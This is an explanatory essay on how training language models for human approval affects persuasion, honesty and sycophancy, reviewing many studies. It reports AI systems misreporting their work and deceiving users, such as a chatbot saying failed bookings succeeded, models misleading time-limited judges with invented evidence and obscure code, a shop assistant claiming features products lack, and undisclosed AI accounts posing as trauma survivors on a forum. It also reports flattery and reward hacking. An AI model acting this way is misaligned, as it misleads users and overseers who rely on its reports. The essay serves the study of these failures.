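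Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the study's conditions, which counts against the idea that models persuade mainly through charm. But persuasive claims can be false, and the most persuasive models were less accurate when they used the information strategy. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that strategy and 78% under the others. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, opinions shifted by 15.9 points on average, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% across the study.

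Using the reward model to choose among replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the method added. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies, not individual replies, but it suggests that the reward model was also selecting for something other than the amount of information. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the method added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be because these models' replies differ less from each other, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

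Telling a model to lie did not seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers instructed the large Llama model to invent evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model under the ordinary information strategy, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 points, so the model apparently fabricated little more than it did without the instruction, which weakens the test.

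Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. When the researchers held the total number of claims constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the experiments. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims. If so, selecting for persuasion can make a model less accurate even when listeners don't find false claims more persuasive than true ones.

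### Copying comments that changed someone's mind

A field experiment on ChangeMyView tested imitation of human successes. Researchers at the University of Zurich fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had won a delta, the forum's award for changing the original poster's view. They described the results in a short paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each reply to either the fine-tuned model or a set of general-purpose models. For some posts, the general-purpose models also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's earlier activity.

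| Who wrote the reply | Replies that won a delta | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 89th | 75th |
| General models | 16.8% | 99th | 97th |
| General models with personal details | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |

The percentiles compare each success rate with those of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Experts were users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

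The fine-tuned model beat the average commenter and most of the experts, which appears to support claim (b), though general models not trained specifically on winning comments did almost twice as well. Every reply was also the best of 16 drafts, chosen by another model in a knockout tournament. The 9.0% therefore reflects both imitation and selection, and the success rate with a single draft could be considerably lower.

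The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The general replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the fine-tuned replies came only from GPT-4o. The general drafts gave the tournament more variety to choose from, and Claude and Llama may have been better at persuasion than GPT-4o.

The sample was small. After the researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, 478 remained, or about 160 for each kind of reply, so the fine-tuned model's success rate is based on roughly 14 deltas. Its 95% confidence interval is 5% to 14%, which overlaps slightly with the interval of 12% to 23% for general models without personal details. All three AI groups clearly beat the average human reply, but it is much less certain that fine-tuning made the model less persuasive.

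The forum's users had not agreed to take part and did not know that AI was writing the replies. In April 2025 the moderators made the experiment public and complained to the university. They pointed out that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that some accounts had posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university said that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly, and the researchers decided not to publish the work formally.

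The false identities also affect what the results mean, since posters may have changed their minds partly because they believed they were hearing from someone with first-hand experience. Like inventing evidence in the LessWrong anecdote, claiming a false identity is a way to win approval that an honest writer with the same arguments would not have.

### Learning from a weaker and a stronger version

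Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had more success with a different kind of training data. Companies often promote the same thing several times in slightly different words. The researchers searched 13.2 million company tweets and found about 1.57 million pairs in which the same account posted similar content within 45 days and one tweet received far more likes than the other. They call the task of turning the weaker version into a stronger one "transsuasion".

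They trained Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to rewrite the weaker tweet as the stronger one. They also trained it to guess which of two tweets had more likes and to write a tweet for a requested number of likes. Before training, Vicuna picked the more popular tweet 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards it did so 79% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o.

The rewritten tweets improved too. The researchers rated them with the Elo system used in chess, where a higher rating means winning more comparisons. Vicuna's rating rose from 877 to 1304, slightly above GPT-4o's 1251. On a few tasks the best version scored higher than popular human-written tweets. GPT-4's rewrites improved weak tweets but made popular ones worse, while the trained model improved popular tweets a little.

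This is the best evidence among these experiments that a model can learn from human successes and then surpass them, but the model surpassed them only in predicted likes. Likes measure appeal, and nobody checked whether the new tweets changed anyone's beliefs or purchases. The judge was another Vicuna model, trained on the same data plus the tweets held back for testing. A model that learned from the same likes could have picked up the judge's particular preferences, including its mistakes.

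The method also involves more than copying approved work, because the model sees the weaker version alongside the stronger one and can learn how they differ.

### Why copying winners may gain so little

A likely explanation is that persuasion succeeds mostly because of factors outside the text. Some listeners are ready to change their minds, and on some topics few people have firm views. If so, keeping only successful attempts mostly selects for receptive listeners and easy topics. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, but the numbers from the British study fit it well.

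The precision of Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates implies that, among people who started with the same rating, final ratings varied with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Suppose that the conversations themselves differed in persuasive quality by a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the rest of the variation came from the listeners and from chance. The correlation between a conversation's quality and its outcome is then 2/15, or about 0.13. Keeping the top quarter gives a selection intensity of 1.27, so

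gain in persuasive quality = 0.13 × 1.27 × 2 points ≈ 0.34 points

Even a model that copied the selected conversations perfectly would gain only about a third of a point, close to the measured 0.26. Keeping only the top 1% would raise the gain to about 0.7 points but leave only around 400 conversations to train on. If quality varied by 4 points instead of 2, a perfect copy of the top quarter would gain about 1.4 points, well outside the study's confidence interval. The real model did not copy perfectly, so imperfect imitation could also explain part of the shortfall.

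The researchers had tried to remove the influence of listeners and topics by comparing each outcome with a prediction based on the listener's age, politics and initial rating. But that prediction couldn't account for how open to persuasion the listener was that day.

A delta is probably an even noisier signal, because it depends on one person's yes-or-no decision. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, calls the award "idiosyncratic" and says it almost certainly misses smaller changes of opinion. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) describes a test in which models read paraphrases of a successful and an unsuccessful comment and guessed which had won. They were right 50% to 54% of the time. The paraphrasing may have removed the wording that made the difference, the models may have been poor judges, or the winning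 comments may often have been not much better than the losing ones.

People also find it hard to tell which advertisements will succeed. Singh and colleagues examined more than 1,000 advertisements on which a large company's marketers had spent over ten million dollars. The amount spent on an advertisement did not correlate significantly with its performance.

Methods that compare alternatives can avoid some of this noise. The reward model that ranked 12 replies compared options for the same person at the same moment, so that person's general openness could not affect the ranking. It had also learned from both failures and successes. The tweet pairs held the sender and subject roughly constant, and each count of likes combined many people's reactions. By contrast, Dalmiere and colleagues compared arguments for the same claim but scored each one by a single reader's change of opinion, which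 may be why training on the winning and losing arguments gained so little.

A second possible reason is that the models had already learned common persuasion techniques in pre-training. Fine-tuning on successful examples would then mostly change their style, as Zhou and colleagues suggested for LIMA. In the Zurich experiment, fine-tuning could even have hurt performance if the model picked up forum users' habits and lost some of the strengths of a general model.

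Under either explanation, copying popular answers could still affect persuasion. A vote total on a busy page reflects many readers, so it measures appeal with less noise than one person's change of mind measures persuasion. A model trained on top-voted answers might therefore gain more in appeal than these models gained in persuasion.

### Models against the best human persuaders

Models can now out-persuade paid human persuaders in text conversations without any training on selected persuasive successes. In a 2025 trial led by Philipp Schoenegger, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers. Claude succeeded more often than the humans, whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong. But the humans were ordinary online workers who earned bonuses for doing well, so the trial is weak evidence about how Claude compares with the best human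 persuaders.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents. They ran a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their AI opponents were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to rely on information.

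As in the earlier British experiments, people rated a policy before and after a text conversation. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
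| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual did better than AI either. The highest estimate for any one person in the comparisons with online workers and debaters was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average. Of the people who started out against a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the groups of humans.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be chance.

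Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points).

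Even then, AI was about as persuasive as the best group of humans in the study. In Cunningham's terms, it roughly matched the best demonstrators when limited to human length and speed, and surpassed them when it could write more.

This route to superhuman persuasion differs from copying the confident tone of popular writers. The models in this study used fewer emphatic words than the humans. They also hedged less, but adjusting for both habits did not reduce their lead. In Schoenegger's trial, however, emphatic language helped explain the model's advantage, so tone may matter more in some settings.

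Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² of 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.75), where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A model can therefore become more persuasive by making more claims, without becoming more competent.

The results are weaker evidence about pure imitators, because commercial models are trained with much more than imitation. A model trained on popular forum answers would write just as fast, but it would also learn the usual length of a forum answer, so it might not use its ability to write more than people do unless someone asked for long replies. If longer answers win more votes, as they tend to on Stack Overflow, selecting the most upvoted answers would itself train the model to write longer ones.

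AI was also better than people at persuading others to donate money. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to the charity.

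## What changes when selection for approval is repeated

In the experiments on copying persuasive texts, researchers filtered a fixed set of examples and trained on what was left. A developer who runs a chatbot can keep going, because the chatbot produces new examples all the time:

1. The model writes two or more answers to each question.
2. An audience picks the answer it likes best, or a reward model predicts which one that would be.
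3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the winning answers.
4. The new model writes the next batch, and the process starts again.

Step 3 is still plain imitation, but from the second round on, the model that writes the examples has learned from earlier winners. A habit that wins votes in one round therefore appears more often among the next round's candidates. In the British persuasion experiments, choosing among a dozen replies helped much more than copying past successes, and this loop trains the model on examples chosen in a similar way.

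### How a rare trick becomes common

Filtering once and keeping a fraction q of outputs makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as before. Keeping the better of two answers, for example, can at most double an answer's probability. If the model copies the filtered distribution exactly, the same limit applies to harmful outputs.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive the general rule for best-of-n selection, where the factor is at most n. They also point out that repeating the selection M times is equivalent to choosing once from n^M candidates, so ten rounds of keeping the better of two are as selective as a single choice from 1,024.

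Suppose that one in 10,000 answers about duplicate rows falsely claims that the writer has tested the command on every common database, and that an answer with this claim always beats one without it. If the claim's starting share is p, its share after M rounds of keeping the better of two is

1 − (1 − p)^(2^M)

| Rounds | Share of answers with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.02% |
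| 5 | 0.32% |
| 10 | 9.7% |
| 13 | 56% |
| 15 | 96% |

A developer who read 100 answers after the fifth round would probably not see the claim once. Eight rounds later, most answers contain it.

In principle, one very strict filter on human writing would have the same effect as repeated selection. But matching 15 rounds would mean keeping only the best 1 in 32,768 answers, which would reduce a million human answers to about 30. The loop needs only two candidates per question at a time, and the model can write as many new ones as the developer wants.

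Real voters are less consistent than the ones in this example. If they prefer the answer with the claim 75% of the time, a rare claim becomes 1.5 times as common in each round, or about 58 times as common after ten. At 60%, it becomes only about six times as common. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models users who usually but not always pick the output they like more. In its formula, too, the factor per round stays below the number of candidates.

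Adding human writing back in at every round also slows the spread. Suppose a very rare claim always wins, but a quarter of each training set is the original human answers. After ten rounds, the claim is about 86 times as common as it was at the start, instead of 1,024 times. If half of each training set is human, it is six times as common after ten rounds. If three quarters is human, it never becomes more than 1.5 times as common.

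### From copying to optimising

Nobody instructs the model to win votes at any point in this loop, but it ends up close to a model that a developer trained for exactly that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises

average score − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed. A smaller β lets the model change more in return for a higher score. Sessa and colleagues show that a perfect copy of best-of-n outputs solves this problem exactly when β = 1/(n − 1) and the score is based on the share of the original model's answers that a given answer beats. For one round of keeping the better of two, β is 1. After ten rounds it is 1/1,023, so the model is barely penalized for moving away from the original.

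With inconsistent users, the penalty shrinks more slowly. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when such users choose among a very large number of candidates, t rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. The average score keeps rising as long as some outputs score higher than others. It approaches the highest score the original model could reach, and lower-scoring outputs disappear.

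The audience's tastes may change as well. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add users whose tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. If the developer trains only on winning outputs, an output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others, and users come to like it best. Many different outputs could take over this way, so the winner need not be the one users would have preferred at the beginning. Mixing in enough reference data, such as human writing, prevents the takeover. The paper assumes that exposure changes people's tastes, so its results can't show how quickly this would happen on a real platform.

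All these results assume that the model copies the winners perfectly. Ng and Dodgson (2026), in *Success Can Still Fail*, tested a real loop in which a small coding model had to delete disposable files without touching protected ones. A program checked each attempt, and the researchers trained the model on its recent successes plus a fixed set of other examples. With plain fine-tuning, the model succeeded in only 3.2% of test cases by the sixth round. Every such run stopped between the sixth and eighth rounds because the model produced too few successes to train on. A modified method that gave less weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and penalised distance from the original model, reached 92.3% after ten rounds.

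The factor of 1,024 is therefore a maximum, and a badly run loop may never get near it. But a loop based on votes wouldn't run out of winners, since one of two bad answers can always get more votes than the other.

### One round with a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran one round of the loop and measured both the gain in approval and the accompanying harm. They had two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

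For each of 1,024 items per task, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose one of the two versions. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that most audience members chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and then tested it on 1,024 new items.

In the table below, "contests won" is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o judged whether each text was harmful, for instance whether a pitch contradicted the product description.

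| Task and model | Contests won | Type of harm | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
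| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | Populism | 23.02% | 24.45% | +6% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.69% | +6% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 0.98% | 1.24% | +27% |

Some of the relative changes look large because the starting rates were so low. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation was an increase from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15. That difference could easily be chance, and Qwen won almost no additional sales, so it hardly gained success by being less honest. Llama had the largest gain in sales with barely any more misrepresentation, and its social media posts contained less disinformation than before.

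If we treat the texts as independent, only one of the ten measures of harm, Qwen's disinformation on social media, rose clearly more than random variation would produce. But nine of the ten rose, which is harder to explain by chance.

That result did not recur when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, simulated people described only by facts such as their age, education and income. After Qwen was trained on that audience's favourites, its rate of disinformation on social media fell by 12%. The models still won more contests, and populism rose again, by 25% for Qwen and 14% for Llama. The models seem to have learned populist framing more reliably than disinformation, which fits the view that approval mainly selects for appeal.

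Qwen's disinformation in the original experiment also rose by a factor of 2.4, although exactly copying the winning text from each pair could at most double it. The excess may be due to chance or to a side effect of fine-tuning, which can change a model in ways unrelated to which texts won.

El and Zou also trained the models to both copy the winning texts and predict the audience's comments. With this method, Qwen won 57.5% of contests on social media, while disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the 189% increase highlighted in the paper's summary.

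The researchers checked one result with people by showing them product descriptions from the original Llama and from the version trained with audience comments, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience's comments can make a model's writing more appealing to real people, at least for Llama's sales pitches. But the participants didn't buy anything, and nobody tested whether the trained model described the products better.

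A simulated audience may also be easier to fool than a real one. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. They suggest the simulated audience may have favoured texts that matched its own style.

### Many rounds with users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot in repeated rounds until user satisfaction stopped rising. The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers selected the top 1/16 and bottom 1/16 of conversations by user feedback, then trained the chatbot to make the best ones more likely and the worst ones less likely.

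Keeping the top sixteenth of outputs can make a behaviour up to 16 times as common per round, or 4,096 times after three rounds, and training on the failures could push a model further. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had almost always behaved well. The chatbot learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage people who wanted to drink, steal or become violent. In another scenario, it tried to book a ticket, got an error message that the user couldn't see, and learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

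The researchers then varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving sensible advice to everyone else. This earns those users' approval without losing anyone else's, so repeated selection for approval doesn't select against it. The chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

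Two remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking scenario, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

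These chatbots learned from failures as well as successes, so they were not pure imitators. But in early experiments, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned the chatbot only on the best conversations from each round, which is approval-filtered imitation in a loop. They report similar results, though these came more slowly and less reliably. They give no figures, but this suggests that repeated selection is enough to produce the harm.

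The researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful replies would win approval. The study therefore shows what repeated selection does when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward them. The profiles of the 2% also included hints that they were gullible, although the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

### Hearts and thumbs from real users

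Later evidence from real users shows milder versions of the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta's chatbot, whose users can mark a reply with a heart but do so for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten existing versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained to win hearts, the model's scores closely tracked changes in the actual rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

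They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by repeatedly choosing the best of four replies. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, and the researchers varied how much weight they gave to hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was about 0.1%, the larger weight raised it from roughly 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages.

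The predicted scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, the chatbot began to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. This association helped predict reactions to ordinary replies, but it became unreliable once the chatbot could raise its score just by saying goodbye.

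OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings, and thought newer training data and changes to the model's memory might also have contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

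Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. A company that chooses its releases partly by how much users like them is slowly and repeatedly selecting for approval, even if it never trains on votes.

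### A headline for every article

In his 2025 talk *How to Train Your Agent*, Kyle Corbitt described a more extreme result. He wanted a model that could write popular titles for posts on Hacker News, a technology news forum. He first trained a reward model on existing posts and their upvotes, then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write titles that the reward model would score highly.

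For about 1,000 training steps the titles improved, at least in Corbitt's judgment as a regular reader. Around step 1,200 the score jumped. The model had begun to give every article the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce", regardless of its content.

The reward model's score was reasonable, since Corbitt thought the title probably would get upvotes. Real readers would presumably have stopped upvoting it after seeing it a few times. The sudden jump also resembles the spread of the false claim in the table above, which stays rare for many rounds and then takes over. But reinforcement learning works differently from repeated imitation, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

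Corbitt fixed the problem by adding another language model to judge whether the article supported everything in the title. This was easy because all the evidence the judge needed was in the article.

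## Why it matters whether the audience can check the answer

Unlike the judge that checked Corbitt's headlines, most people who ask a chatbot a question have nothing to compare the reply with, which is often why they asked. In 2021 the alignment researcher Beth Barnes wrote that a developer can train a model to persuade just by asking people whether it persuaded them, but has to pay experts to check its explanations in order to train it to explain things correctly. Because the first kind of feedback is much cheaper and faster, persuasion is easier to train, even for a developer who would rather have a model that explains things correctly.

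The same difference exists on a programming forum. Upvoting the reply about duplicate rows takes a second, while running its command on a test table takes several minutes. In the selection model, voters who can't check an answer don't reward competence directly, so their votes improve competence only to the extent that appealing answers also tend to be right.

Barnes also described how users who can check that an assistant is reliable on everyday matters may come to trust it on questions they cannot check. On contentious subjects, Barnes thought an assistant might get the best feedback by arguing well for what the user already believes and presenting a weak version of the other side. Later experiments tested parts of these forecasts.

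### Philosophy, where no agreed check exists

The gap between convincing answers and correct ones is probably widest in philosophy. Experts can check a medical explanation if someone pays them, but philosophers disagree about what would make an answer to a moral question correct, or whether anything would. A developer who wanted a model to get better at philosophy would probably ask professional philosophers to grade its arguments. Their grades would reward arguments they find convincing, and no outside standard would show how many of those arguments are right.

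*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* (2026) warns that training a model to be better at philosophy could make it better at persuading people of mistaken positions. It suggests a narrower use, in which a model helps to write formal proofs and a computer can check whether the conclusions follow from the premises. The economist John Harsanyi did something similar by hand in 1955, when he derived a form of utilitarianism from assumptions about rational choice. A valid proof is real progress, but people can still disagree about the premises, which they have to judge by how plausible they seem.

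In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful because people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers could grade models until the models were somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models could then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. If several different models reached the same answer, that would be some evidence for it.

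The plan depends on graders who can tell good reasoning from reasoning that merely impresses them, and it isn't clear that they can. If they can't, each generation of models will learn to produce what the previous generation mistakenly rates highly. Models trained on much the same human writing could also agree because they share its errors. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the process might never converge, since it could produce an excellent Kantian and an equally excellent utilitarian. The post gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

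### Judges who run out of time

Many questions have a definite answer that takes more time to check than an audience is willing to spend. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studied two tasks like this. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model received a question about a passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answers. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs, and each program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, which averaged 34 per set.

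The researchers then trained both models by reinforcement learning on signals that were easier to obtain. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing only the two easiest tests, to imitate people in a pilot study who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

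35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronics judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted: before → after | Judges' error rate: before → after |
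|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the judges ended up choosing the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

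Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic after training, which the judges found harder to follow. Its faulty programs could still pass every test that a judge thought of, and one did so while passing only 26.8% of the full set. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

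*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), a re-analysis by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, found serious faults in the reading task. The training code had cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward models saw no passage, so they could never check the answer it gave. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

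They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward still came from a general reward model rather than an answer key, so approval became a useful guide to correctness once the reward model had access to the passage.

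In a further run, Fluri and colleagues reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the new model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but unlike in the original, it didn't fall as the reward rose. The article on ICLR Blogposts attributes the original decline entirely to the missing text, and this run doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The older model, or the way it had to answer, must have contributed as well.

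Jiaxin Wen, the original paper's first author, defended the design by arguing that people with little time can't check long documents either, so a reward model that isn't given the passage resembles real supervision. Common training software also shortens long texts, and companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have no alternative. Wen still maintains that the deception was unintended, but accepts that people could reasonably define "unintended" differently.

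This is a fair defence of the uninformed judge, since many people rate answers without reading the sources. It defends the uninformed model less well, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the passage from the model that had to give them. The original paper also didn't mention that the passages were shortened.

The programming result has held up better than the reading result. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the loss of information was much less severe than in the reading task. A limit of 384 tokens per program may also have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Fluri and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the tests with human judges, so the effect of these faults is still unknown.

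In an experiment in the original paper's appendix, the researchers rewarded the reading model only for correct answers, and its accuracy improved. Its arguments were also less convincing after this training, and judges often said they were unsure. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could have learned something about being right all along, perhaps from the wording of the answers, but the reward models did not reward it for doing so. The model may therefore have learned to persuade even though it could have learned to be right more often.

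### An assistant that could see the truth

A cleaner test is to show the model the truth and hide it from the audience. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated shop. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth.

The shop offered three versions of a product, such as a television. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about it. The assistant could see the specifications, which sometimes omitted the feature. During training, a large Llama model played the customers and picked the conversation that left them more satisfied from each pair. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on those preferences, then tested the models' claims about the cheapest product in 3,600 scenarios. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

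| What the specifications said | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, customers could learn very little from what the assistant said. Suppose half of the products have the feature. Before training, a customer who heard from the assistant that a product had it could be 88% sure that it did. After training, the customer could be only 59% sure, barely above the 50% chance without asking.

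The researchers also put the same facts to the model as multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each option. By this measure the model still largely knew the truth. They summarised the difference between what it knew and what it said in a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's probability that a statement is true and its claim that it is true|

An index of 0 means the model's claims always match its beliefs or always contradict them, and 1 means the claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285, so the model had kept much of its knowledge but become less likely to report it.

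False claims rose by 56 percentage points even where the specifications plainly said that the product lacked the feature, and by 64 points where they didn't mention it. Missing information made the problem only slightly worse, which counts against the idea that models use persuasion only when they can't be right.

The trained models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which also varied what the simulated customers knew when they rated the assistant. In one version of the training, they rated the conversation as soon as it ended; in the other, they first learned whether the product they chose met their needs. A language model simulated these outcomes separately from the conversation, so the assistant could not improve its rating by raising false hopes.

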